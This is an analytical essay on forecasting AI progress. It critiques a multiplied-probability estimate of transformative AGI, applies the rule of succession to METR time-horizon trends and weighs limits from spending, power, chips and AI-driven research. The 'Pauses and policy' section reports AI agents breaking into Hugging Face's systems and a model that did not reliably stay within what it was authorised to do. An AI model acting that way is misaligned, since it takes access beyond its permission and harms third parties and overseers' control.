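Three and a half years after the paper appeared, its cost step looks much too pessimistic. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day. At the paper's lowest price for computation equivalent to a human brain's, $2,400 would have bought about 35 seconds of it in 2023, and would buy little more than a minute if chips have since become cheaper at the usual rate. These agents are not AGI, but they succeed at 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. AI can evidently do a good deal of skilled work with far less computation than the paper attributes to a brain.

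The algorithm step also looks more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in 2023 that GPT models had little ability to plan, reflect or search, and reasoning models arrived the following year. They also used self-driving cars as a warning that early progress can mislead. Of 31 forecasts they collected, made between 1940 and 2023, 27 had already proved too optimistic, and the other four were still open. By April 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. This weakens one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reasons for doubt but doesn't refute them, because they had allowed for commercial success this decade.

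The evidence on learning is mixed. Reinforcement learning on many checkable problems at once is roughly what the second step requires, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement, and we can infer even less from their results about jobs where feedback takes months. Progress in software is also weak evidence about whether anyone can build tens of millions of capable robots a year.

So far none of the five derailments has clearly put the 2043 deadline out of reach. If their risks were spread evenly over the period, getting this far would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%. If a forecaster also raised the algorithm step to 80%, the learning step to 60% and the cost step to 36%, and left the robot, chip and power steps unchanged, the product would be about 2%. That is five times the original figure but still well below the contest judges' lowest estimate.

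Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took low share prices as a sign that investors didn't expect transformative AGI. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion, while they calculated that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of a $100-trillion-a-year market for ten years would be worth $10 trillion. In September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about 45 times the earlier valuation. This weakens their evidence considerably, though the new valuation is still less than 2% of the $10 trillion they calculated.

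### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that a person can make almost anything look improbable by this method, including things that have already happened. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It has three parts: failing to condition each stage properly on the earlier ones, leaving out other routes to the same outcome, and hesitating to assign very high probabilities.

Reluctance to write down high probabilities can make the final estimate much too low. If ten steps really have a 98% chance each, the chance of all ten is 82%. Someone who thinks 98% sounds overconfident and writes 90% instead will get 35%.

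The standard example of poor conditioning is election forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six "stages of doom" and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown that his support lasts, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be much higher than 50%.

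One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A commenter on the paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it premature to call the method a fallacy. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had based the idea on two examples, and that the second, an estimate of whether people frozen after death will ever be revived, can't be checked yet. He also noted that businesses routinely get decent sales forecasts by multiplying the shares of visitors who click, sign up and pay. But businesses can measure each of those rates on thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the invention of AGI.

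Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They say their conditional probabilities often differ greatly from their unconditional ones. For instance, they assume that a world on the way to transformative AGI will build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world. They also assume higher risks of war and regulation there, because a country that sees a rival close to AGI may feel its economy and security are at stake.

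### Objections to the ten steps

Critics found several probabilities that didn't seem to fully account for earlier steps having succeeded. The 30% risk of a war that delays AGI comes largely from the possibility that China will invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But this risk is estimated for a world where chip production has already grown massively, and much of the new production would probably be outside Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too closely tied to where chips are made today.

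Regulation raises a similar problem. Strict rules would slow research and chip production as well as deployment. So if AI has passed the first five steps by 2043, strict rules are less likely to have been in force, and the estimated chance of avoiding regulation should be higher than it would be without that information.

Another objection is that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do happen, they will probably finish just before the deadline. That would leave little time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards. Sanders replied that earlier derailments, such as a pandemic in 2030, also count. The first five figures give the chance of AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance that nothing does, in a world that would otherwise have reached AGI.

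The critic answered that the list should then also include events that could speed up AGI when it would otherwise arrive too late. He suggested an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of making up for the delay, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher probabilities.

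The critic conceded that 5% may be too generous, because on the paper's figures most late worlds would miss the deadline by decades. At 1% each, the total is about 3%. This is still eight times the original estimate, because a small product is sensitive to anything left out. Anyone defending 0.4% must be confident that all the unlisted routes together have a chance well below 1%.

Another critic objected that progress in one step can often make up for a shortfall in another. Efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips, and very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will exceed its average by requiring every quantity to exceed its own average. If each quantity is as likely to be above its average as below it, the sum has a 50% chance of exceeding its average, but this method gives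 one in 32, or about 3%.

Sanders rejected the comparison because the paper multiplies conditional probabilities and considers a wide range of computing needs before settling on figures for cost and chips. The critic had already withdrawn part of his complaint about the cost step for that reason. The critic also objected that a war would make AGI harder to build, not impossible. Sanders replied that the 70% already refers to wars that delay AGI past 2043. That answers the objection to the war estimate, but the paper still doesn't allow for an unexpectedly good algorithm making up for a war.

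They also disagreed about how fast AI can learn. The critic expected running ten thousand copies at once to shorten the training time at least tenfold, enough to meet the deadline. Sanders thought slow real-world feedback would often prevent this. He observed that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however intelligent and well read. The speed of learning probably differs between jobs, and the paper's definition is demanding because it requires nearly all of them.

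### What past successes say about the next step

People who extrapolate trends also multiply probabilities, but they raise their estimate for the next step after each success. The simplest way to do this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Applied to a trend, the rule assumes that each doubling has the same chance *p* of arriving on time, and that the forecaster starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

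Successes make the high values more credible. If *p* were 50%, a run of eight successes would happen only once in 256 tries, but if it were 95%, it would happen 66% of the time. After *n* successes, each value of *p* has a weight proportional to *p*ⁿ. The chance of *k* more successes is the average of *p*ᵏ with these weights, which works out as

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1).

METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours between March 2023 and February 2026, which is roughly eight doublings. Four more would take it to 192 hours, slightly more than a month of work. With *n* = 8 and *k* = 4, the rule gives a probability of 9/13, or 69%, that all four happen.

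Multiplying step by step gives the same answer. The chance of the first new doubling is 9/10, and each success raises the chance of the next, to 10/11, then 11/12, then 12/13. The table compares this with using 9/10 for every step.

| Past successes | Steps still to come | Rule of succession | Same chance at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 69% | 66% |
| 8 | 8 | 53% | 43% |
| 8 | 40 | 18% | 1.5% |
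| 0 | 6 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

The two methods nearly agree for a few steps but differ greatly over a long list. The fourth row corresponds to Silver's six stages. A forecaster who knew only that Trump had the same unknown chance at every stage would have started at 50%, as Silver did, but reached 14% for all six.

The rule of succession is in effect Lindy's law with doublings in place of years. Replacing *T* with *n* + 1 and *t* with *k* in Lindy's formula, *T*/(*T* + *t*), gives the rule. Someone who extrapolates METR's trend this way should expect four more doublings but consider eight more only slightly more likely than not.

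The 69% also depends on how the forecaster counts successes. METR's horizon rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes in the 14 months after GPT-4 came out. If "on time" means within seven months, at least one of the eight doublings was late. With eight successes and one failure, the chance of four more successes in a row falls to 49%. A forecaster who cares only about the eventual level may ignore the slow year, since faster growth later made up for it. But then a future slow year shouldn't count as a failure either.

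The biggest assumption is that *p* stays the same. People who make conjunctive arguments reject it by naming things the next steps need that past steps didn't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that raising a $1 training budget a thousandfold requires only $1,000 and a few rented chips, whereas raising a $1 billion budget that much would require new factories and power plants. They also reproduce a joking extrapolation of DeepMind's costs from 2011 to 2018, which had DeepMind soon outspending the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Google's income combined, and which didn't come true.

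Forecasters who extrapolate the trend can reply that past progress also required things nobody had done before. For example, a sceptic writing in 2023 could have listed the move to reasoning models as an obstacle. The two sides therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether the coming steps will be like the past ones.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the past record applies can average the two cases. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the next four doublings resemble the last eight, and a 30% chance that they depend on something new, for which the record is no evidence. The rule gives 69% in the first case and 20% in the second, where *n* is zero, so the weighted average is 54%. Most of the argument about AI would then be about whether 70% is the right weight, and evidence about particular obstacles could change it.

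### Testing a list before multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities works only if every item on the list is necessary for the outcome being forecast. Transformative AGI may need cheap robots, but METR's time horizon could keep doubling without robots and even if models cost $1,000 an hour to run. The 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI is therefore not an estimate of the chance that exponential growth continues. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect astonishing advances in AI before 2043. They also tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step's probability to 100%, which raises the total to 0.7%.

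When one item can make up for another, the forecaster should estimate the combined amount instead of requiring a minimum from each. The paper does this in its cost step, where better hardware and more efficient software both count toward the same improvement of five orders of magnitude. Its estimate for chip production also allows for needs ranging from about 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to about a billion, which would be nearly impossible.

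Shared causes can matter just as much. Suppose four steps depend on how much AI speeds up research. There is a 50% chance that it helps a lot, which gives each step a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it helps little, which gives each a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 13% chance that all four succeed. The correct answer is 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

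One critic thought that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robot control were aspects of a single trend. Sanders agreed that many of the factors are strongly correlated, but said the conditional estimates already account for the correlation. For readers who disagree, the paper suggests a rough correction, which is to keep the probability of the least likely step in a linked group and set the others to 100%. For those four steps, this raises the combined probability from 2.3% to 16%, and the total to about 3%.

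The length of a list is also partly the writer's choice. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a starting probability of 9% for transformative AGI. They admit that someone could have described two futures without it and 20 with it, and started from 91%. If splitting one step into three changes the answer, the forecaster probably hasn't made the probability of each new step conditional on the earlier ones.

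A list that passes all these checks can still contain bad probabilities, so it helps to test the method on past progress. In March 2023, a forecaster might have asked whether the time horizon would rise from four minutes to 12 hours within three years. A reasonable list might have included a new way to train reasoning (40%), enough problems with checkable answers (60%), reliable use of tools (50%), affordable long runs (60%), money for much larger data centres (70%) and no war or strict regulation (85%). The product is about 4%, yet the horizon did reach 12 hours within the three years.

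This list is invented, and hindsight may have made the steps look too separate or the estimates too low. A fair test would need many dated lists, written before the outcomes were known, to see whether events given a 4% chance happened about 4% of the time. Sanders has a good record in forecasting contests, including a top prize in SciCast, a technology tournament. But he says most of the technology questions covered months or years, not decades, and that he wouldn't put much weight on his past success.

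## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

Forecasters can measure many of the inputs to AI progress, such as chips, electricity and researchers, even though they can't measure the probability of a future invention. Each input has a growth rate and some kind of limit, so forecasters can check a trend in AI's capabilities against the trends in its inputs.

### Splitting the trend into its parts

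*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the growth into three factors. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as it did a year earlier. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching the same performance takes only a third as much computation. The first two factors give nearly fourfold yearly growth in training compute. All three give about elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the amount of computation the same results would have needed with the old algorithms.

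Because the factors multiply, it is easy to work out what happens if one of them stops growing.

| What keeps improving | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Spending and hardware | 3.8-fold | 6.3 months |
| Hardware alone | 1.5-fold | 20.5 months |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute multiplies by 2.72. Elevenfold annual growth in effective compute amounts to 2.4 such steps, which implies a rise of nearly 16 points a year. The index has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year. If spending stopped growing, the same calculation gives just under 10 points a year.

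The match is less impressive than it looks because researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as whatever improvement the growth in computation doesn't explain, so the parts are almost bound to add up to the total. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and whether later stages of training are included. With those two figures, effective compute grows between 5.6-fold and 37-fold a year.

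Improving algorithms also takes researchers, and computation for their experiments. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At the higher rate, a company of 5,000 people would employ 405,000 after four years. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute stays at 100 while efficiency rises from 50 to 400, capability doubles until efficiency reaches 100, then stops growing. The second row of the table, where algorithms keep improving at the old rate after spending stalls, may therefore be too optimistic.

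### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program announced in October 2017. From 1959 to 2012, the doubling time had been about two years, even through the AI winters.

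OpenAI gave reasons to expect growth to continue. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but added that it couldn't tell from past trends how long this one would last.

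Two months later, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* when the trend would become unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year and the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because of a small error in his formula, which moves the dates by a few months.) He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Companies would then reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so he concluded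 that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the rapid growth in compute could just as easily suggest that extremely capable systems were further away. One reason is that if past advances depended on growth this fast, advances would become rarer once growth slowed.

The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI described it. AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run for nearly four years. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run by October 2021 would have used about 18,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but the actual largest used only about four times as much. Growth then picked up again. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010, or a doubling every five to six months.

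OpenAI was right that absolute limits were far away and that training compute would keep growing quickly. It was wrong about the pace, insofar as it expected the 3.4-month doubling to last. Carey reports that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, told a congressional committee to expect another five years at that pace. The last points on the chart were Go programs on which DeepMind had spent unusually heavily, and they made the line steeper.

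Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and he said it might end before companies reached the limit of what they could spend. It did end before then, when the record run had cost about a two-thousandth of what he thought a company could afford. The limit has also risen since his estimate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That covers all of the company's computation, not one experiment, but it is two and a half times what Carey thought the richest companies could afford. A calculation like his gives the latest date a trend could end, and that date is valid only while the assumed spending limit is correct.

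### How long the money can last

The same calculation now involves much larger sums. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware put their planned spending at $725 billion, up 77% from 2025. The table extends that growth rate and assumes that world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

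| Year | Spending by the four firms | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output each year. If their spending keeps growing at this rate, four companies would account for about a fifth of all investment in 2030 and more than all of it in 2034. The growth rate therefore has to fall within about seven years unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. Spending seven trillion dollars in 2030 is possible, but no industry has reached that share of world investment so quickly.

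The companies' accounts already show the strain. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times figures. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) concludes that even these highly profitable firms can no longer pay for their expansion from their own income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. After the results came out, the four firms lost about $900 billion in market value.

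Cloud sales are growing very fast, though. Google's cloud division doubled its sales to $30.7 billion in the quarter, and Amazon's grew by 39% to $46 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. Together, these three businesses grew by about 56%, which is still slower than the 84% growth in spending. As long as that gap lasts, lenders and shareholders have to supply a growing share of the money.

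Analysts expect spending to grow more slowly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre companies in 2027, which is at most about 60% more than the four firms plan to spend in 2026. Other companies may add to that growth. SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion this year, has budgeted $278 billion for data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

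Slower growth in spending would slow AI less than people might expect. If spending on computing hardware grew 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their old rates, effective compute would still grow about sevenfold a year. Its doubling time would lengthen only from 3.4 months to 4.2. A fall in spending would slow AI much more, and companies that depend on outside investors are more exposed to one.

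### Power, chips, memory and data

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for power stations and chip factories to be built. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030, assuming runs last two to nine months. The table gives its central estimates as multiples of GPT-4's training compute. The last column shows when training compute would reach each estimate if it grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

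| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times GPT-4 | late 2029 |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | early 2031 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | spring 2031 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 1,000,000 times | early 2033 |

By these estimates, the trend can continue until about the end of the decade. The estimates are very uncertain, and supply would keep growing after 2030. But exponential growth would reach the constraints in quick succession. Even if somebody solved the power problem completely, fourfold annual growth would reach the limit on chips little more than a year later.

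*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every 13. The largest AI sites draw about one gigawatt in 2026, so at that pace the largest in 2030 would need about 13 gigawatts. A single company's power capacity can grow faster for a while. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts. Tripling every year until the end of 2030 would take it to about 460 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as the United States uses on average, so OpenAI's power growth will probably slow well before then.

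The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The largest training runs have grown faster, which is possible only while they take a growing share of the total. That share can still rise somewhat, since only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs and most of the rest went into experiments. Moving all of it into a single run would allow one more tenfold increase, equal to about a year and a half of growth at the trend rate for the largest runs, but would leave nothing for the experiments that improve algorithms.

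AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and three companies make almost all of it. Like chip factories, new memory plants take years to build, so output in 2028 depends largely on what those companies have already decided to build. Delays are already having a small effect. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, or about 3%, because capacity it was buying from other firms was delayed.

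Data is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to count it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and purpose-made exercises for later training. Filtering probably works only once, because the bad pages are then gone. The supply of exercises is easier to expand, and AI can help write them. Genewein and colleagues think models may overcome a data shortage by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the world. This has worked best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage would probably first slow progress in areas that need judgement.

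### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several forecasters have estimated when these limits will take effect. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer to build. They estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding on a project and using it. Suppose investors wait for the results of one project before paying for another ten times as large. If the first step takes two years, the next three and the one after that four, yearly growth falls from 3.2-fold to 2.2-fold and then to 1.8-fold. The argument depends on investors waiting, but many now commit to the next project before seeing the results of the last. They can keep growth up for longer this way but lose more if demand is lower than expected.

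Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onward. Like Hilton, he thinks the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary. He wrote in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but that another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by a million. His argument doesn't rule out a boost from some new method.

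The most explicit forecast comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that algorithms improve according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the computation used for experiments, *λ* measures how much experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate *g*, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at the rate (*λ*/*β*)*g*. Slower growth in compute therefore holds back progress twice, once through smaller training runs and once through fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

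As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Plotted on logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes, flattening a little at the top. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On those projections, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than if the trend continued.

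Those dates now look too late because they start from the old seven-month doubling time, and METR has since measured horizons well above that trend. The table applies the theory to the newer pace. It starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 that doubles every four months, and compares steady growth with growth that slows to half that rate in January 2028.

| Time horizon | Steady growth | Half the growth rate from 2028 |
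|---|---|---|
| One month of work | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| Ten years | September 2029 | spring 2031 |

The slowdown comes too late to affect the first milestone, but it delays the last by more than a year and a half. Whitfill and colleagues also found longer delays for harder milestones. Someone who expects compute growth to slow in 2028 can therefore make the same forecast for 2027 as someone who extrapolates the trend, but a very different one for 2031.

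The theory also leaves out research labour, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. METR later found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute, which is hard to explain if compute is the only input that matters.

### AI that does AI research

AI itself could make up for slower growth in the other inputs, and the companies' own figures suggest that it already contributes a good deal. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation going to AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas technical workers in a METR survey put the gain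 at 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code and people's impressions of their own speed are poor measures of research progress, and both companies have reasons to report impressive numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens in their model if the following product is greater than 1:

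(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms).

The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is the 6.5 index points from earlier. The middle term, the increase in research productivity from each extra index point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

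To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Even if AI now makes research four times as productive, which they consider very likely an overestimate, the gain is only about 9% per point. The product is 0.56, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

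A loop below the threshold can still add a lot to progress. With a product of 0.56, an initial improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, then one 0.31 times as large, and so on. Together, they total about 2.3 times the initial improvement. If AI only doubles research productivity, the product is 0.28 and the total is about 1.4 times. This feedback increases the progress that comes from growth in staff and compute, but progress still fades if that growth stops.

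The finding also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and they believe the true figure has been increasing. For instance, if productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the latest gain would be about 17% per point. Their estimate is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it doesn't show that one is far off.

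Bottlenecks could weaken the loop even after it passes the threshold. Suppose training a model uses equal amounts of computation for two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating all the computation in that process would halve the total, and AI could then reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI is much better at problems with quick, checkable answers than at deciding which new design is worth months of testing.

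A short acceleration would also be hard to interpret while it was happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a simpler model, that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback. Improvements that companies share can also make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

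Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the philosophical case for doubting sustained accelerating growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad expects AI research to meet the same difficulty, as chip research already has. He also argues that predicting such growth is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

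Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people, which is much stronger than the claim that present growth will continue for a few years. Both economic models already include diminishing returns, and growing research effort has so far made up for them. His argument is therefore strongest when applied to the period after companies can no longer hire more people or buy more chips. AI could then supply the extra effort, but only if it improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

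### Pauses and policy

These calculations assume that companies will use every input they can get, but in 2026 some chose not to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after more incidents with its agents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

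Pauses this short hardly affect a trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week stop would leave it about 8% below the old trend, a gap too small to detect on METR's chart. A six-month stop would leave it at about a third of where the old trend would have put it. In both cases, growth could then continue at the old rate. An agreement to slow down permanently would have a larger effect, because the horizon would fall further behind the old trend every month.

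Shelving a release has a different effect, because a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. A chart of public models would then show a slowdown even if progress inside the company continued. Customers would get better models more slowly, but the chart would mislead anyone trying to forecast what the company will be able to build.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the industry needed to set a pace. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't, so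 public agreement among some executives is weak evidence that growth will slow.

Local opposition can also limit the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is only about an eighth of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone, and developers can move some projects elsewhere. Opposition would matter more if states or countries began to refuse data centres altogether.

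The chance of a deliberate stop probably rises as AI improves. OpenAI paused because its agents had become capable enough to break into another company's systems, and more capable agents could do more harm. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the risk of a pause only from how rare pauses were when models were weaker. The forecast also has to consider which future abilities would make companies or governments intervene.

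## Combining the estimates and scoring the forecast

The methods described so far give different answers for AI. Lindy's law makes another year at the recent pace likely and another ten years unlikely. The limits on money, power and chips allow rapid growth until about the end of the decade, while Hilton expects the recent pace to fade sooner. A forecaster who finds each partly convincing can combine them in a mixture by describing a few paths growth could take, estimating how likely a given result is on each path, and averaging those estimates, weighting each by the probability of its path.

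### A forecast for one year ahead

METR's time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. To forecast it for February 2027, suppose it follows one of three paths. On the slower path it doubles every eight months, close to the threefold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* gives for the years before 2024. On the middle path it doubles every four months. On the faster path it doubles every three months, which is about METR's rate since 2024. No path will be exactly right, so suppose also that the measured horizon has roughly a two-thirds chance of landing within a factor of two of its path.

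| Path | Horizon in February 2027 | Chance of at least 24 hours | Chance of at least a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34 hours | 69% | 1% |
| On trend | 96 hours | 98% | 21% |
| Faster | 192 hours | over 99% | 58% |

The forecaster now needs to weight the three paths. The on-trend path requires three more doublings on schedule, which has a 75% chance under the rule of succession after eight past doublings. Under Lindy's law, counting from April 2024, the recent pace had a 65% chance of lasting another year. Neither rule accounts for what drives the trend, which could change in either direction. The boost from reinforcement learning may run out, and AI may speed up AI research. It would be reasonable to lower the weight on the on-trend path to 50% and split the rest evenly between the other two. The chance of a month-long horizon is then 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% + 0.25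 × 58%, or about 25%.

These weights are a judgement, so the forecaster should check what other weights would give.

| Weights (slower / on trend / faster) | Median horizon | At least 24 hours | At least a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 91 hours | 91% | 25% |
| Equal thirds | 88 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 52 hours | 81% | 13% |
| 10 / 50 / 40 | 118 hours | 96% | 34% |

The sceptic in the third row and the enthusiast in the fourth agree that the horizon will probably at least double, but they disagree much more about whether it will reach a month of work. The assumed spread around each path matters about as much as the weights. Suppose the spread is wider, so that the measured horizon has a two-thirds chance of landing within a factor of four of the path, which is closer to the uneven growth in METR's chart. The first row's 25% then becomes 34%, and its 91% becomes 80%.

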